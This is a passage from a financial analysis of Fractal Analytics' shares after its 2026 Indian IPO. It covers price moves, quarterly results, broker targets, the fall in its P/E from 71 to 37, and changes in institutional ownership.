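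The method is crude. Fractal's high P/E and data analysis work may have made it more sensitive to the news than the large exporters in the index. If its value fell one and a half times as fast, the gain in the bottom row would be about 5% instead of 1%. If investors thought its AI products partly protected it, there may have been no discount.

Fractal also had a chance to restore the discount when bidding closed. The index had lost 9% since the directors approved the price band, and the company could have set the final price as low as ₹857, but it chose the maximum of ₹900. The index fell another 5.5% on 12 February, when investors could no longer withdraw their bids. Even at ₹857, buyers would have lost about 1% by the end of the first day of trading.

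## Share price and results since listing

Fractal's profit has grown quickly since the IPO, but its share price has fallen. Investing.com's *Fractal Analytics Ltd (FRAL)* lists the most recent price, from 12 November or soon after, as ₹792.75, 12% below the offer price. Profit over the latest four quarters was 68% higher than over the last four reported before the IPO. The shares therefore traded at about 37 times yearly profit, roughly half the multiple at the IPO.

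### Up to ₹1,100 and back

The shares fell for most of their first three weeks. They closed at ₹808.65 on 25 February, according to Trendlyne, and at about ₹755 on 5 March, when Fractal published its first results as a listed company. Revenue had grown 21%, and the next day the shares rose 5% to ₹793.

The shares had climbed another 39% to ₹1,101.55 by 7 May, according to Upstox's *FRACTAL ANALYTICS LIMITED Shareholding Pattern* (2026). This briefly brought them within 1% of the ₹1,110 that private investors had paid in July 2025.

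Fractal published its March-quarter results on 11 May, four days after this rise, so they did not cause it. Profit had more than doubled, and the shares touched ₹1,097.55 the next day. But according to Choice India's *Fractal Analytics shareholding pattern* (2026), they closed at ₹1,033.95, which was lower than before the results. Trendlyne gives a price of ₹935.45 for 13 May, so the shares lost about 12% in two days.

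The likely reason was revenue, which grew by 3.7% over the previous quarter, when the brokerage PL Capital had expected 8.3%. Profit margins were better than PL Capital had forecast. The sellers seem to have cared more about slowing growth than about the doubled profit, which investors who knew little about the business might have cheered. Some may have sold to take profits after the steep rise.

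The shares recovered to about ₹1,005 on 5 June and then fell again, losing about 9% in the two weeks before Ashwath Bhat, the finance chief since January 2021, resigned on 6 July. The price fell another 2.5% to ₹850 the next day. Reuters, in a note on Zerodha, described the stock as up 0.3% since the IPO, but it measured from the first-day close, and buyers in the IPO were down 6%.

The shares closed at about ₹806 on 10 August. Kotak Institutional Equities then set a target of ₹1,000, 24% higher, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Fractal Analytics Share Price* (2026), and the price rose about 2% the next morning. The September-quarter results had a much larger effect, with the shares trading about 13% higher on 4 November, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's report on the results. The most recent price is ₹792.75, which implies a price of about ₹700 before the results if the shares kept the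 whole gain.

### Fractal and the Nifty IT index

The Nifty IT index fell 12% between 11 February, when bidding for Fractal closed, and 4 December, from 35,095 to about 30,926. Business Today's *IT shares* (2026) reported a rise to 31,555 the following Monday, which implies the 4 December figure. Fractal's shares also fell 12% from their offer price. Measured from Fractal's first day of trading, both the index and the shares were down about 6%.

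The match is partly luck, because the two prices may be up to three weeks apart and the index gained almost 5% on 7 December alone, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *IT Stock* (2026). Still, an investor in the IPO did no better than one who bought the whole sector, even though Fractal presented itself as a different kind of company.

The Nifty IT index reached 27,705 on 30 September and then gained 16% in about three weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India’s Nifty IT Index Gains 16% From Sept. 30 Through Oct. 22* (2026). In the six months to early December, the IT services companies Coforge and HCL Tech rose by as much as 57%. Fractal's most recent price was 21% below its level of 5 June. Investors were paying more for some long-established IT companies and less for Fractal, which called itself a pure-play AI firm. This does not fit well with the idea that they were gradually learning to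 value AI, unless they had also decided that AI would help the older companies.

### Four quarters of results

Fractal has reported four quarters since it listed:

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Profit | Growth on a year earlier | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | ₹8.54 billion | 21% | ₹1.00 billion | 9% | 11.7% |
| March 2026 | ₹8.86 billion | 17% | ₹1.16 billion | 109% | 13.1% |
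| June 2026 | ₹9.13 billion | 20% | ₹0.72 billion | 92% | 7.9% |
| September 2026 | ₹9.57 billion | 20% | ₹0.79 billion | 139% | 8.3% |

The first two rows come from Fractal Analytics' *Newly Listed Fractal Crosses INR 1,001 m Net Income in Q3* (2026) and its May announcement, and the third comes from its *Performance Update* (2026). The last profit figure is the ₹332 million earned a year earlier, increased by the 139% growth reported in the company's *Fractal delivers its first ever $100 million revenue quarter* (2026). A Reuters report in VCCircle gave ₹812 million for the same quarter, probably because that figure excludes losses attributed to minority shareholders in Fractal's subsidiaries.

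Investors who bought at the IPO price of ₹900 had to trust that the second half of FY26 would be far better than the first, and second-half profit was three times as high. Full-year profit rose 30% to ₹2.87 billion, which put the post-issue valuation at 54 times FY26 profit. INDmoney and Sushil Finance had calculated a multiple of 109 by doubling the weak first-half profit.

The growth rates of 92% and 139% look high partly because profit was poor in the same quarters of 2025. Fractal earned ₹1.52 billion in the half-year to September 2026, compared with ₹0.71 billion a year earlier and ₹0.73 billion the year before that. Profit for that half of the year therefore doubled in two years, or grew by about 44% a year. In the June quarter, operating profit rose by 42%, less than half as fast as net profit. Investment income and a one-off gain explain part of the difference.

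The falling rupee also accounted for much of the revenue growth. If a client pays $100 in both years and the dollar rises from ₹86 to ₹95, Fractal's revenue from that client grows by 10% in rupees. Companies therefore also publish constant-currency growth, calculated as if exchange rates had not moved. Fractal's was 9% for the June quarter, against 20% in rupees. PL Capital's *Fractal Analytics (FRACTAL IN)* (2026) had put it at 15% for the nine months to December 2025. This marked slowdown, not visible in the rupee figures, is a plain reason for the shares to fall over the summer.

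The slowdown came mainly from technology, media and telecom clients, who supplied about a fifth of revenue. Their spending fell by 19% in the March quarter, which Fractal blamed on problems at particular clients, and by 22% in the June quarter. Without this group, the Fractal.ai division would have grown by 37% in rupees in the June quarter. The decline could be temporary, but Fractal's reliance on a few large clients may always have made such a decline likely.

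Velamakanni hopes that large contracts and acquisitions will speed up growth. Fractal was talking to 20 to 25 startups in November and would consider paying up to ₹10 billion, about 7% of its market value. All its growth in the June quarter came from the existing business, but once it buys companies, investors will have to separate acquired revenue from the rest.

Fractal has also become more open about its software products, which matters for the dispute over whether it is an AI company or a services company. These products made up 4% of revenue in the September quarter, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics bets on large AI deals, partnerships to drive growth* (2026), so investors who had guessed before the IPO that product revenue was small were right. Product sales had grown by 39% to an annual rate of ₹1.5 billion, or about $16 million.

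Management wants product sales to reach an annual rate of $100 million within 12 quarters, according to Investing.com. That would require growth of about 84% a year. At the current growth rate of 39%, product sales would reach about $43 million in that time.

### What the brokers thought

PL Capital rated the shares "buy" on the day they listed, with a target of ₹1,260. It expected revenue to keep growing faster than the workforce, stock option costs to shrink, and software subscriptions to raise margins. It forecast profit growth of 44.5% a year to FY28. After the December-quarter results, it cut its sales forecasts by 2–3% and lowered its target to ₹1,110.

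On 13 May, with the shares still well above their March level, PL Capital changed its rating to "hold", with a target of ₹1,040. By October it had returned to "buy", with a target of ₹1,020. Its estimate of Fractal's value had fallen 19% in eight months, but its advice changed mainly according to whether the shares were cheap enough.

Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs began covering Fractal in late March. Morgan Stanley called the company a "challenger" in technology services and saw its 47% gross margin as a sign of quality. The shares traded at 27 times Morgan Stanley's forecast of FY28 profit, which was high for the industry, but the bank thought growth justified it. It rated the shares "overweight", meaning that it expected them to do better than others. But its price target in May was ₹964, 12% below the shares' peak that month.

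Goldman Sachs rated the shares "neutral", although it expected revenue to grow by 20% a year until FY30 and pointed to Fractal's presence in fast-growing fields such as advanced analytics and AI.

Mint, the newspaper that had carried Velamakanni's complaint, asked on 9 June whether Fractal was "an AI leader, or expensive IT bet". The shares were trading at about 40 times expected FY27 earnings. Mint pointed out that the ten largest clients supplied 51.9% of March-quarter revenue and that 68.4% came from the United States. In Fractal's favour, it noted that revenue would have grown by 27.5% in FY26 without the technology, media and telecom clients.

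At June's share price of about ₹1,005, a multiple of 40 implies a profit of roughly ₹4.3 billion in FY27, about 50% more than in FY26. Fractal earned ₹1.52 billion of that in the first half. To reach the total, its second-half profit would have to be about 30% higher than a year earlier. That is possible, but investors had already paid for that much growth in June.

Kotak raised its price target to ₹1,060 after the September-quarter results, and ICICI Securities raised its target from ₹1,090 to ₹1,280. In mid-November, five analysts rated the stock a buy, two a hold and one a sell, with an average target of ₹969. The average had been ₹1,064 in June, though from fewer analysts, according to Stock Analysis' *Fractal Analytics Limited (NSE:FRACTAL)* (2026).

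Kotak, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs belong to groups that ran the IPO, which gives them some reason to favour Fractal. However, targets from PL Capital and ICICI Securities, whose groups did not run it, were no lower. The coverage also bears on Velamakanni's remark that the market needed educating about AI, because by August eight analysts were publishing forecasts for Fractal. Investors used this analysis, which was far more than they had in February, and still paid a lower multiple.

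### How the P/E fell from 71 to 37

The table shows Fractal's market value divided by its profit over the four most recently reported quarters. Market value is calculated using the 172.0 million shares in issue after the IPO.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Profit over four quarters | P/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | ₹900 | ₹2.19 billion | 71 |
| 6 March | ₹793 | ₹2.27 billion | 60 |
| 7 May | ₹1,102 | ₹2.27 billion | 84 |
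| 12 May | ₹1,034 | ₹2.87 billion | 62 |
| 7 July | ₹850 | ₹2.87 billion | 51 |
| 11 August | ₹824 | ₹3.21 billion | 44 |
| 12 November or soon after | ₹793 | ₹3.68 billion | 37 |

The table's starting P/E is 71 rather than the familiar 70 because it uses profit up to September 2025 instead of FY25 profit. Investing.com calculated a similar P/E of 37.5 after the latest results, against 20 for comparable companies. If staff used all their rights to acquire shares, the table's final P/E would be about 43.

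Higher profit accounted for most of the fall in the P/E. At the earlier P/E of 71, profit of ₹3.68 billion would have implied a share price of about ₹1,513. The actual price was little more than half that.

A company's P/E can fall without investors losing faith in it. Suppose a company earns ₹10 a share and investors pay ₹700, a P/E of 70, because they expect it to earn ₹17 next year. If it does, and the price stays at ₹700 because it already reflected that growth, the P/E drops to 41.

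If investors were learning to value Fractal, its P/E should have held steady or risen. It rose from 60 to 84 in the spring, but most of that gain disappeared within a week, once the March-quarter profit entered the calculation and investors saw the weak revenue. A reader could conclude from the March to May figures alone that investors were coming round to Velamakanni's view.

Expected growth does not fully explain the 12% fall in the share price either. Shareholders want a return for their risk, so the price should have risen a little over the period if events had gone as they expected. Investors must therefore have lowered their expectations for later years or become less willing to pay for technology shares in general. The slowdown in constant-currency revenue supports the first explanation, and the equal fall in the Nifty IT index supports the second. Investors may also have placed less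 value on profit that came from a weak rupee, because the currency could recover.

### Why ten months of one share cannot decide

An IPO buyer's return depends heavily on the date chosen. The buyer was up 22% on 7 May and down 12% in mid-November, although Fractal's business was much the same on both dates.

Chance alone could also produce a gap of this size. If a share typically moves 2.5% a day and each day's move is independent of the last, it typically moves about 35% over 200 trading days (2.5% times the square root of 200). Fractal's 12% fall is well within that range. A fall or rise of that size is therefore poor evidence of whether investors understood the company.

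It is also impossible to know what Fractal's P/E would have been without the year's other news. A better understanding of the company among investors could have raised its P/E while fear of AI's effect on the whole industry lowered it by more. A group of similar listed Indian AI companies would help separate these effects, because their P/Es relative to other technology shares could show a common pattern. There was no such group because Fractal was the first to list.

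### Who bought and who sold

Changes in ownership give a little more evidence. The figures for February and March come from Upstox, and those for June from Trendlyne's *Fractal Analytics Shareholding Pattern for Feb 2026*:

| Owner | February 2026 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign institutions | 40.62% | 40.48% | 40.87% |
| Indian mutual funds | 6.89% | 7.95% | 6.95% |
| Founders and related holders | 16.97% | 16.97% | 16.97% |

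The February figure for mutual funds matches the 11.85 million shares they received in the IPO. They bought about 1.8 million more by the end of March, while the price was mostly below ₹900, and sold about 1.7 million in the next quarter, when the price passed ₹1,100. Investors who buy low and sell high usually have some idea of what a share is worth to them, so the funds' trading looks more like disagreement over price than an inability to judge the company.

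However, a few managers could account for the whole pattern. Only 12 mutual fund schemes held Fractal in March, according to Motilal Oswal, and two of them, run by SBI and Sundaram, held more than half of the funds' Fractal shares.

The foreign total is a poor measure of how much new investors held. TPG, which had owned its shares since before the IPO, held 22.27% of the company in March, and Quinag Bidco probably held about another 12%. That leaves 6% to 7% for all other foreign institutions, slightly less than the mutual funds held.

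The number of foreign investors rose from 68 to 106 in the June quarter, while Indian mutual funds were selling. This would be expected if foreign investors understood AI better, but their stake in the company grew by only 0.4 percentage points, and Indian funds had been buying in the previous quarter.

Indian fund managers may get to know Fractal better through its clients. In August the company set up a business unit for large Indian companies (Fractal Analytics, *Fractal establishes India Business Unit to meet increasing demand*, 2026). India had supplied only 8% of Fractal's revenue before the IPO.
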